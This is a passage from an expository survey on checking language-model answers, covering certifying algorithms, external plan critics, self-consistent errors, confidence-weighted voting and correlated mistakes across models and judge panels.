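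An accepted witness shows that the answer is right for this input, even if the program fails on others. Users can therefore rely on individual answers from a program they have no reason to trust in general. This makes witnesses attractive for language models, whose makers can't prove that the models will answer correctly. But McConnell and colleagues acknowledge that many problems still have no known suitable witnesses.

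### Language models paired with sound checkers

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes a loop in which a language model generates plans and external programs check them. Each program, or critic, tests one aspect of the plan, such as its timing, its use of resources or whether each action is possible at that point in the plan. A critic can simply reject a plan, report one fault, list every fault or suggest a replacement for part of it, and the model then generates another plan.

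A language model may also act as a critic of a plan's style or of how well it suits the user. But the system returns a plan only if every "hard" critic, which tests correctness, has approved it. Whether an accepted plan can be wrong therefore depends on the hard critics, even though the model affects how often the system finds a plan.

The experiments used puzzles such as Blocksworld, in which a plan has to rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. GPT-4 alone solved about 34% of one set of these puzzles. Feedback from VAL, a program that checks plans against a formal description of the puzzle, raised the success rate in Blocksworld to 82% within 15 rounds. When the researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions, the success rate with feedback was only about 10%, because the model rarely suggested a workable plan. Even then, every plan the system returned was correct according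 to VAL. When the loop failed, it returned nothing, so the user could tell it had failed.

Kambhampati and colleagues also claim that language models cannot plan or check plans by themselves. Their evidence comes from models that are now very old, and systems such as DeepSeekMath-V2 can often find real flaws in their own work. The case for external checks doesn't depend on this claim, since better models can also use a checker. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), Kambhampati's group applied the method to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and found signs that reasoning models gained more from the checker's feedback than earlier models did.

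### What makes evidence checkable

Evidence must meet four conditions for other people to recheck it. It must support a stated claim that is precise enough to turn out false. It must include an artefact that others can examine, such as a pair of factors or a computer program. A procedure must connect the artefact to the claim, and its soundness must not depend on who or what produced the artefact. Different people who follow the procedure must get the same result.

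A checking procedure is sound if it accepts false claims with at most a small, known probability. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes guarantees that limit false acceptance for every possible producer from averages over a set of tasks. It describes "self-proving" models, which must convince a fixed checker that each answer is correct. Training affects how often such a model succeeds, but the checker's guarantee holds for any model.

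A guarantee of this kind need not be absolute. In an interactive proof, a checker poses randomly chosen challenges to the program that makes a claim. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) describes six families of tasks in which the chance of accepting a false claim is below 2⁻²³, or about one in eight million, whatever strategy that program uses. Running such a check twice with fresh random choices would lower the limit to about one in 70 trillion. Asking a model verifier twice gives no such limit, because it may make the same mistake both times. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses language models as verifiers. It claims no formal soundness for them and measures how well their verdicts separate right answers from wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the verdicts were little better than chance.

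The table applies these requirements to six kinds of output.

| Output | Claim that others can check | Artefact and procedure | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of 17 to 3 | The model gave this answer 17 times | Recount the saved samples | Whether the answer is right |
| Confidence of 97% | The model gives the answer this score | Run the same model on the same prompt | Whether the answer is right |
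| Verifier's written critique | A particular step is false | Work through the step and the objection | Whether the other steps are sound |
| Passing test | The program gives the expected output for this input | Run the test again | Whether the expected output is right and other inputs work |
| Quotation with its source | The source contains these words | Look them up | Whether the source is right and the quotation is fair |
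| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Run a proof checker | Whether the statement means what the asker intended |

A vote tally can meet all four requirements, but it supports a claim about the model's behavior, which is only statistically related to whether the answer is right. A 97% confidence score is also only statistically related to correctness. A single wrong answer can't refute the score, because it may be one of the three in a hundred expected to be wrong.

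Scores and votes can also be hard to reproduce. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) compared the judgments of a panel of four models, but one model's provider has since retired the version used, so nobody can reconstruct the panel exactly. Saved responses would still allow a recount, but not an exact rerun. A quotation can also be hard to recheck if its source disappears or few people can access it.

A passing test shows what a program does on one input, while a formal proof can cover infinitely many cases. Both still require human judgment, but the user can see what has to be judged, either the list of tested inputs or the formal statement.

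### Critiques that point to a specific flaw

A written critique can be testimony or checkable evidence, depending on its content. Suppose a model generates the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every positive whole number n, along with an argument for it. One verifier's critique is only that the argument is unconvincing, which is testimony. Another verifier gives a counterexample, n = 40, where 40² + 40 + 41 = 1681 = 41². Anyone can check this with a little arithmetic, and it refutes the claim even if the verifier is usually unreliable or found the example by luck.

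Goldman makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect justification. A listener has direct justification when they can judge for themselves that an argument's premises are true and support its conclusion. Indirect justification is an inference from how well someone argues to how much they probably know. This can be legitimate, for example when one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, but Goldman warns that polish and quick replies are poor signs of knowledge. Language models write fluently whether or not they are right, so a user who can't follow a critique has little basis for judging whether it is correct.

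A developer can make critiques easier to recheck by requiring the verifier to quote the step it considers faulty, state why the step fails and, where possible, give a counterexample or calculation. A program can sometimes check the counterexample or calculation. If the objection is mistaken, these details also make the mistake easier to find.

A confirmed counterexample refutes the claim, but a confirmed false step refutes only the argument, and the conclusion may still be true. To make an approval checkable, the verifier would have to justify every step, which amounts to writing a more detailed proof.

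### When a success rate is enough

Supporters of verdicts can reply that a measured success rate is evidence. We rely on such rates when we act on a medical test or weather forecast, and an answer with a 97% chance of being right is often good enough.

Whether to check further depends on the cost of the check and the cost of an error. Suppose a check costs $5 and always finds an error, and that 3% of the unchecked answers are wrong. If an error costs $50, each check saves $1.50 on average, which is less than the check costs. If an error costs $10,000, each check saves $300 on average. Requiring external checks everywhere would waste time and money that could go towards the cases where errors do the most harm.

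Goldman suggests that a track record may be a layperson's best evidence about an expert. Few people can now verify a prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to. After enough successful predictions, a layperson can reasonably trust the next one without understanding astronomy. A model's success rate is similar evidence, and it depends on someone having already found the right answers to earlier questions by other means.

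The main limitation of labelled questions is that somebody has already managed to answer them, whereas users may most want help with questions that nobody has answered. An error rate measured on the first kind may not hold for the second. Confirming a very low error rate also requires a lot of labelled data. Even if 300 labelled cases show no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%.

### Scientists rely on testimony too

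No scientist repeats every experiment they cite. Most people who know that Cole factored 2⁶⁷ − 1 have never done the multiplication. Even someone who uses a certifying algorithm trusts the checker, the programming language and the computer. If testimony were worthless, people would know very little, and Goldman explicitly resists that conclusion. A layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons, without knowing what the expert's reasons are.

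This reply shows that trust is unavoidable, so the case for external checks depends on how much has to be trusted and who can correct an error. Doubters can multiply Cole's factors themselves, and one person who gets a different result can expose a mistake for everyone else. Goldman also thinks laypeople may often presume that scientists are partly independent, because they criticize each other's work, although he notes that experts in the same field commonly share influences. Experiments are needed to determine whether the same presumption is justified for different language models.

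### Questions without an external check

The most serious practical objection is that most questions have no external check. No program can establish that an essay is persuasive, a business plan is wise or a friend will like a present. For such questions, a model's judgment may be the best evidence the user can reasonably get, and a rule that accepts only checkable evidence would leave them with none.

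Kambhampati and colleagues accept part of this, noting that in planning NASA missions, human and automated critics can at best report "no objection" from their own point of view. Kambhampati's *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) adds that nobody can write a sound checker for tasks that rely on unwritten know-how. With nothing to expose a language model's errors on these tasks, it is easier to mistake the model for a good critic.

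A program can often check some parts of an answer but not others. For example, it can confirm that a travel plan stays within budget, but not that the traveler will enjoy it. Deciding which parts are checkable takes judgment. In *Not Self-Decidable*, four models from three companies disagreed about which requirements a checker could decide and which needed judgment, so a developer can't safely leave this decision to a single model.

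### Checks that test the wrong thing

An external check can be repeatable and still miss an error. McConnell and colleagues give the example of a program that is supposed to sort a list. A checker that confirms only that the output is in order would accept a program that threw away half the items, so the checker must also compare the output with the original list.

A subtler example is finding the shortest distance from a starting point to every other point in a network. One checker confirms that the start has distance zero, that no single link offers a shortcut, and that every other point's distance equals some neighbor's distance plus the length of the link between them. McConnell and colleagues prove that these checks are sufficient if every link has a positive length. But suppose the start has one link, of length 1, to point U, and links of length zero join U and V in both directions.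 The true distance to both is 1, but the checker would accept zero for both because each distance justifies the other. Numbering the points can fix this by letting a zero-length link justify a distance in only one direction.

Mistakes of this kind also affect checks on language models. A plan that VAL approves is correct only according to the domain description, which people may have written with a model's help. A proof checker can accept a proof of a formal statement that differs from the original question. On Question C, the model's answer would pass a test based on the same misreading.

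A written check at least gives other people something to inspect and correct. Mehlhorn and Näher found unstated assumptions in some of LEDA's specifications when they had to write checkers for them. One early program, for example, worked only on networks in which every point had at least one link.

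## Do agreement and confidence expose the mistakes a model repeats?

An error that the model repeats across samples wins the vote and raises agreement, so any warning has to come from another signal, such as the model's token probabilities or its own rating of the answer.

### Errors with no dissenting samples

Tan and colleagues studied self-consistent errors, the extreme case in which the greedy answer and 15 further samples all give the same wrong answer. They compared nine sizes of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on science questions (SciQ) and trivia (TriviaQA). As the models grew, inconsistent errors became much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Larger models therefore made fewer mistakes overall, but resampling could reveal a smaller share of them.

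The researchers then tested how well four scores separate right answers from wrong ones. For each model, they built two test sets with equal numbers of errors. The errors were all self-consistent in one set and all inconsistent in the other. The table gives the range of AUROC over four models and both sets of questions.

| Score | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
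| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier reading the model's internal states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

For Llama3.1-8B on SciQ, the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.88 to 0.46. A result like this is almost inevitable, because an error repeated in every sample has zero entropy, the lowest possible score. A right answer can at best tie with it, and any variation makes the right answer look less trustworthy than the error. If all the errors had zero entropy, an AUROC of 0.46 would mean that 92% of the right answers did too.

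The other scores are a fairer test because they don't depend on agreement. P(True) was still somewhat useful on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.68–0.75, but its AUROC on SciQ was 0.53–0.66. The classifier did best, so the models' internal states contain some information about repeated errors that is missing from their samples. However, the classifier needs labelled examples, and its AUROC fell to 0.69–0.79 when the researchers trained it on one set of questions and tested it on the other. Adding a second classifier, which used a different model's internal states as that model processed the same answer, raised the range in the last row to 0.81–0.93.

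All of these models date from 2024 and gave short factual answers without extended reasoning.

### High agreement on hard questions

Ding analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and AIME, with 50 samples per question. Ding measured the rank correlation between agreement among the samples and whether the majority answer was right, which would be 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. The correlation was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, but only between 0.20 and 0.59.

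The full-sized GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers. In 77% of GPQA cases, at least 80% of its samples gave the same answer, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Across all cases, 52% of its majority answers were wrong, so accepting only high-agreement answers would have lowered the error rate by only about 4 percentage points. GPT-4.1 mini's samples agreed less often, and its answers were slightly more accurate.

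These figures come from prompts that did not ask for reasoning, whereas self-consistency was designed for reasoned answers. When participants asked GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step, 28% of its high-agreement answers on GPQA were wrong, compared with 39% without reasoning. The participants also wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded which model versions they used. Ding therefore repeated the comparison with known model versions on 48 questions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1 mini's did, and the two models were equally accurate, but the sample was too small to confirm that agreement was a worse guide to correctness for GPT-4.1 than for GPT-4.1 mini.

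Some of the agreement may come from the order of the options. Ding shuffled the options on 48 GPQA questions and found that GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer in every order on only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1 on 56%. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. After shuffling, majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. A preference for certain letters doesn't easily explain the fall, because each letter was the right answer to 12 of the 48 questions. The fall could be due to chance, since the confidence intervals overlap, or the models may have memorized some questions with the options in their original order.

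Ding also tested three newer Claude models on 48 questions, with ten samples each. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. But it scored only 58% overall, whereas the much smaller Qwen3-30B-Thinking scored 72% on the full test in Komiyama and colleagues' experiments. Something in Ding's set-up probably lowered Opus's score, so its error rate may be a poor guide to the model's performance in normal use.

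Bahuguna, who found that voting lowered two small models' accuracy on most GPQA questions, also compared accuracy at different levels of agreement. When at least 75% of Qwen2.5-7B's samples agreed, the majority answer was right 52.5% of the time, compared with about 30% at lower agreement. Agreement made no clear difference for Llama-3-8B, whose majority answer was right 28.6% of the time at high agreement and 30.4% at the lowest.

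Lucky guesses explain part of this. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction K of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest. With accuracy a, a calculation by Althoubi gives

K = (a − 0.25) / 0.75

Llama-3-8B's accuracy of 27.3% on GPQA implies that it knew about 3% of the answers and roughly nine in ten of its right answers were luck. No score based on a model's output can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. GPQA is therefore an especially unfavorable test of confidence signals for weak models, and the results shouldn't be extended to questions a model can usually answer.

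Bahuguna then looked at the probability of the answer letter, using new samples from Qwen2.5-7B. Even when a sample disagreed with the majority, the model typically gave the letter it chose more than 700 million times the probability of the next option. Across the whole test, this ratio was above about 22,000 in 82% of right samples and 76% of wrong ones, but there was no detectable difference between right and wrong samples for the same question. Bahuguna suggests that the reasoning has already settled the answer by the time the model writes the letter. If so, the letter's probability can't be used in a vote to decide between lines of reasoning that reached different conclusions.

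### Stronger models

The results are less discouraging for models that get most questions right. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 finance questions, mostly from professional exams. They varied each question, for example by paraphrasing it, reordering its options or adding irrelevant text, and scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1. Sixty percent of the errors had a consistency of at least 0.8, and in 77.7% of those the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant.

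Consistency still helped identify errors. About 90% of all the answers were this consistent, and 5.8% of those were wrong, compared with 34% of the others. Withholding the inconsistent answers would have cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, a worthwhile improvement, but most of the errors would have remained. Zhang and colleagues varied the questions instead of resampling the same one. Each question contributed many of their 23,170 observations, so a few repeated errors may have strongly affected these figures.

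In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) sampled five answers from each model to each of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. The six stronger models gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 95% of the questions, and voting raised their accuracy by less than two percentage points. Ku concludes that the errors of leading models are deterministic and that voting can do little to correct them.

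Ku's own counts don't fully support this. GPT-5's first sample was wrong on about 28 questions, and voting corrected 18 of them without making any right answers wrong. The first samples may have been unlucky, since GPT-5 made only about 12 errors in a separate run with single answers. Claude Opus 4 fits Ku's account better, as voting corrected 13 of its roughly 30 errors and introduced four new ones. Both models evidently made some scattered errors and some repeated ones.

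The same pattern appears in agents, which carry out a task through a series of actions. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that agents that acted consistently were right more often overall, but on the hardest tasks 52 of 61 consistent results were wrong. The paper defined hard tasks as those the models usually failed, so a high error rate was expected. Part of the overall link between consistency and correctness comes from easy tasks, on which agents are both consistent and right.

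### The same model with and without extended reasoning

Most current models reason at length before answering. Comparing them with models that answer directly can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models usually also differ in size, data and training. Qwen3 models have a setting that turns extended reasoning on or off, so the same model can be tested both ways. Althoubi did this with two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, on five tests with eight samples per question.

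For each question with at least two wrong samples, Althoubi calculated the probability that two of them, picked at random, give the same answer:

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong samples and nₐ is the number that gave the wrong answer a. Suppose two of the eight samples are right and the other six give 12, 12, 12, 12, 15 and 20. Then C = (4 × 3)/(6 × 5) = 0.4. C would be 0 if all six wrong answers were different and 1 if they were all the same.

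The table shows this index's average and the share of questions that fewer than half of the samples answered correctly. Each cell gives the figure without reasoning, then with reasoning. AMC is another school mathematics competition.

| Test | Index, 8B | Index, 32B | Mostly wrong, 8B | Mostly wrong, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 | 11% → 3% | 12% → 3% |
| AIME | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 80% → 17% | 79% → 14% |
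| AMC | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 | 31% → 6% | 31% → 5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 | 47% → 34% | 39% → 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 | 21% → 15% | 19% → 11% |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers coincided more often with reasoning on. If the setting made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the probability of ten rises out of ten would be 1 in 1,024. The comparisons aren't fully independent, though, because they involve only two models. Several of the individual differences are too uncertain to support a conclusion on their own.

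Reasoning seems to make the errors themselves more alike, at least in Qwen3. The index could also have risen because reasoning fixed the scattered errors and left the questions with one tempting mistake, so Althoubi looked only at questions on which the model made at least two errors in both modes. The index still rose in all nine comparisons with enough questions.

Voting removed about a quarter of the errors on MATH-500 both for reasoning models and for the others, because two effects roughly cancel. Reasoning models' errors are more concentrated, which should make voting less useful. But the spread of wrong answers matters mainly on questions that a model usually gets wrong, and reasoning reduced the average share of such questions from 36.9% to 13.6%. For the 32B model on MATH-500, that meant 15 questions instead of 59.

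The reduction was much smaller on GPQA Diamond, by a factor of about 1.4, and two wrong answers there were the same about three-quarters of the time. Repeated errors therefore remain most troublesome for these models on hard multiple-choice questions.

Agreement was still a good indicator of correctness overall. For the two Qwen3 models, its AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.94 with reasoning on, slightly below the 0.87 to 0.96 with reasoning off. Tan and colleagues' results are compatible with this. Agreement can rank a mixed set of answers well because many errors vary from sample to sample, but it cannot detect the errors that every sample repeats.

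### The dispute over weighted votes

Althoubi also compared seven ways of weighting votes by confidence with a plain vote, using eight models and five tests, for a total of 280 comparisons. After correction for the number of comparisons, weighting was not significantly better in any of them. Before correction, five of the 280 had p-values below 0.05, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

Taubenfeld and colleagues had found the opposite in 2025, when their confidence-weighted vote beat plain voting in nearly every combination of nine models and four benchmarks. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Althoubi's significance tests could not have detected an improvement as small as the 2025 one. That was a relative improvement of about 1.1% with ten samples, measured on benchmarks of 1,320 to 5,761 questions, while Althoubi's had only 83 to 500. With 280 comparisons, the smallest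 p-value must be below 0.05/280, or about 0.0002, to count as significant. To reach that threshold, a weighted vote would have to correct about 14 questions on a single test without making any correct answers wrong. A 1% improvement would correct at most about five.

The weighted and plain votes matched on 98.5% of the questions. Where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If the plain vote was right in the rest of those cases, weighting improved accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points.

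The choice of weights may explain some of the difference. When Taubenfeld and colleagues left out the step that magnifies the gaps between scores, P(True) weights cut the number of samples by 32% instead of 46%.

Extended reasoning is another likely factor, since the 2025 models didn't use it. *Adapter Thickets* (2026) discarded the voters' least probable answers before taking a plain vote. An adapter thicket is a pool of separately trained variants of one model.

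This filter added about half a percentage point for three of the four pools of answers. It added nothing for the fourth, which came from a single variant fully trained by reinforcement learning and had the most correlated errors. That fits Althoubi's finding, because a weighted vote can overturn the majority answer only if some samples give a different one.

Token probabilities may also mean something different after long reasoning. In Althoubi's data, when Qwen3-8B gave its answer's tokens a high probability, the answer was more likely to be right with reasoning off but more likely to be wrong with reasoning on. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examined 8,000 samples from a small reasoning model on two mathematics tests. Ranking the samples by length alone worked at least as well as every confidence score tested. One of those scores came from *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025),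 which filters samples by their least confident stretch of reasoning before a weighted vote. Once the researchers removed the effect of length, that score was no better than chance.

*Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) reports a larger gain, an average improvement of 5.4% over plain voting, from weighting each sample by how its confidence changes during the reasoning. The gains were largest on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. However, *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that weights like those of *Deep Think with Confidence* barely changed the vote with 128 samples per question. The experiments in *Deep Think with Confidence* used 512, so the benefit may depend on having a very large number of samples.

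*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) describes a method that cuts a line of reasoning short, has the model complete it again, and gives more weight to answers the model reaches again. The model returned to right answers more often than wrong ones across the models and benchmarks tested, and the paper proves that, with two possible answers, this difference can let the right answer win when it would lose a plain vote. The method could therefore help with a case like Question B, where 30% of the samples give the right answer, but it would do little for Question C, where almost every sample contains the same misreading.

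Confidence seems to work better for weighting votes than for replacing them. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), one score gave 79.6% accuracy when used to weight votes but only 73.9% when used to pick a single answer from the same 256 samples. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a small gain from weighting. With 16 samples per question on TriviaQA, a plain vote scored 78.6% and a weighted vote 79.1%, while a perfect chooser would have scored 87.2%, so weighting gained only 0.5 of a possible 8.6 percentage points.

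### An experiment on current models

Agreement between samples exposes scattered errors, and some repeated errors if a visible minority of samples give other answers. It can't expose an error that every sample shares. P(True) and similar scores sometimes can, but the best evidence comes from small models that are now two years old. It is still unknown whether the strongest current models can detect their own unanimous errors.

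A direct test would need several thousand new questions with short answers and a carefully checked key. Each model would answer every question at least 64 times, with low and high reasoning effort. Researchers would select the questions with unanimous answers and measure how well stated confidence, P(True) and a classifier on internal states separate right answers from wrong ones. If the answers to 90% of 5,000 questions were unanimous and 2% of those were wrong, the test would yield 90 unanimous errors, enough to estimate an AUROC near 0.7 to within about 0.06.

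Researchers could use the same samples to settle the dispute over weighting, provided they choose one method in advance and tune it on other questions. If the weighted and plain votes differ on 3% of questions and the weighted vote is right on two-thirds of those, about 2,300 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Detecting an effect as small as the one in Althoubi's data would take about 32,000 questions.

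Outside researchers would struggle to run all of this. Many commercial services don't provide token probabilities, and none of the leading ones gives access to internal states, so the developers would have to do part of the work. Long reasoning is also expensive to sample. Bahuguna tried to extend the GPQA experiment to three reasoning models through a paid service but failed with all three, because one was unavailable and the other two often used up their token limit before answering. Counting these unfinished replies as errors, or leaving them out, would distort the results on the hard questions, which matter most.

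## Do different models make different mistakes?

A second model can expose an error that the first one repeats in every sample, but only if it doesn't make the same error. People who combine models from different companies are assuming that the models will make different errors. Software engineers once made a similar assumption about human programmers, which two computer scientists tested in the 1980s.

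### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and returns the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, a given pair fails together on one input in a million. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked students at two universities to separately write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests before running on a million more.

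Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave the right output on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) estimates that if the programs had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on only about 127 tests.

Students at different universities made the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that ordinary testing may remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones, which reflect hard parts of the problem or typical human misconceptions. They concluded that the method may be less reliable than the theory of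 independent failures predicts, but not that it is useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents. They had 23 models write the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the first 200 tests. At least two of these programs failed on the same test in 429 of a million further tests, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common fault was again geometric. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can contain them if they form an obtuse triangle. Programs written by different companies' agents shared this fault and often failed on exactly the same inputs.

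When Ron and colleagues tried every possible vote of three programs, voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and the other 47 averaged about 173. The share that never failed rose only from 56% of single programs to 68% of trios.

### Nine judges and about two votes

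Developers often use panels of language models to judge other models' outputs. The effective number of votes measures how much such a panel loses through correlated errors. To calculate it, we record a 1 whenever a judge is wrong and a 0 whenever it is right, and correlate these records for each pair of judges. If k judges have errors with the same variance and an average correlation of r, the variance of their average error is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k times that of a single judge. With n independent judges, it would be 1/n times as large. Setting the two equal gives

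n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0, the panel is worth k votes, and if r is 1, it is worth one. As the panel grows, the number of votes it is worth, n, approaches 1/r, so with a correlation of 0.4 a panel of any size is worth at most 2.5 votes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. Each model decided whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.391, so the panel had 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes.

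All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 290 of them (90.9%), so the odds that a unanimous verdict was right were 10 to 1. The judges were right about 68% of the time on average. If nine independent judges with that accuracy agreed on a question with two equally likely answers, the odds would be (0.68/0.32)⁹, or roughly 880 to 1.

This comparison is inexact because it assumes two options and the task had three. Including the third would make the contrast greater, because independent judges' errors would split between two wrong answers and so coincide less often. If they split evenly, the odds for nine independent judges would be about 226,000 to 1. By the two-option calculation, three independent judges who agreed would give odds of 9.6 to 1, so the nine models' unanimous verdict was worth about as much as that of three independent judges.

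Judges' errors can be correlated even when the judges reason differently, because some questions are harder for everyone. Kohli therefore sorted the pairs into three levels of difficulty, based on how much the 100 people disagreed, and simulated independent judges within each level. The simulated panel was right 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the real one. Shared difficulty accounted for only 7% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with ten levels. The true share could be larger, though, because human disagreement may not reflect how hard a question is for a model.

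The answer key is also debatable when the annotators split, since all nine models may prefer a reading that 45 of the 100 annotators chose. But ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation, because the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed.

Adding more judges hardly helps. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used the same three collections of questions as Kohli and found that 32 judges were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes. Choosing judges from different companies doesn't reliably help either. In Kohli's main experiment, the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, and a panel with only the best judge from each family was worth 1.93 votes. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456, which fits Althoubi's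 finding that reasoning makes one model's errors more alike.

The effective number of votes doesn't always reflect gains in accuracy. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, replaced one judge's vote on computer code with the result of running tests. The effective number of votes barely changed, but accuracy rose by 10 to 23 percentage points on the questions that a single vote decided. There was no gain on other questions, because changing one vote can't overturn a larger majority.

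### Questions that every model gets wrong

The co-failure rate is the share of questions on which every model in a pool is wrong. Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that this rate limits the accuracy of any system that always outputs one of the models' answers, such as a vote or a router (a program that chooses which model should answer). When every model is wrong, such a system can only return a wrong answer, so its accuracy can't exceed one minus the co-failure rate. The limit doesn't apply to a system that writes a new answer.

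Correlations between pairs of models don't determine this rate. In the table, two pools of three models (A, B and C) each answer four yes/no questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong in Pool X | none | A and B | A and C | B and C |
| Wrong in Pool Y | A, B and C | A | B | C |

In both pools, each model is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on one, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But the co-failure rate is 0% in Pool X and 25% in Pool Y. A high limit also doesn't guarantee an accurate majority vote. Pool X has the higher limit, 100% compared with 75%, but its majority is right on only one question, while Pool Y's majority reaches its limit.

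Chen measured the co-failure rate for models available in mid-2026, from leading ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small open models.

| Test | Models | Questions | All models wrong | 95% interval | Best model | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 17 (5.2%) | 3.0–8.1% | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 (7.9%) | 2.6–17.6% | 82.5% | 92.1% |
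| GPQA Diamond | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0–3% | 84.6% | 100% |

On MATH-500, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted a co-failure rate of 2.1%. The actual rate was about 2.5 times as high (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4 times).

These estimates all depend on a few questions, and some of the 17 failures on MATH-500 may not be real failures. The best of the 67 models scored only 83.6%, whereas Komiyama and colleagues measured 92.8% for the small GPT-OSS-20B on the full test. Unless the 330 questions were unusually hard, some right answers were probably marked wrong because of the grading or a limit on reply length.

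The rate of zero on GPQA Diamond is also misleading. When Chen removed the answer options and had the models write their own answers, every model got the same 10 of 79 questions wrong. Guessing probably explains much of the difference. When dozens of models choose among four options, at least one will usually pick the right option by luck, but a router cannot identify which one.

Even when models make different mistakes, it can be hard to pick the right model for each question. On a mix of easier tests with 15 models, a perfect router would have gained 4.4 percentage points over the best single model. A trained router gained half a point, which could have been chance. When Chen gave GPT-5-mini a description of each model's strengths and asked it to choose, it sent every question to the best single model.

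### Agreement on the same wrong answer

When two models both answer a question wrong, they choose the same wrong option more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that pairs of models from a leaderboard of 71 did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

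Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. Faulty answer keys could explain part of this, because questions with a wrong key make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors.

Shared errors distort evaluations that use one model's answers as the key for grading others. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, the grading models overstated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted any wrong answer that matched their own. They also understated the accuracy of stronger models, whose right answers they sometimes marked wrong.

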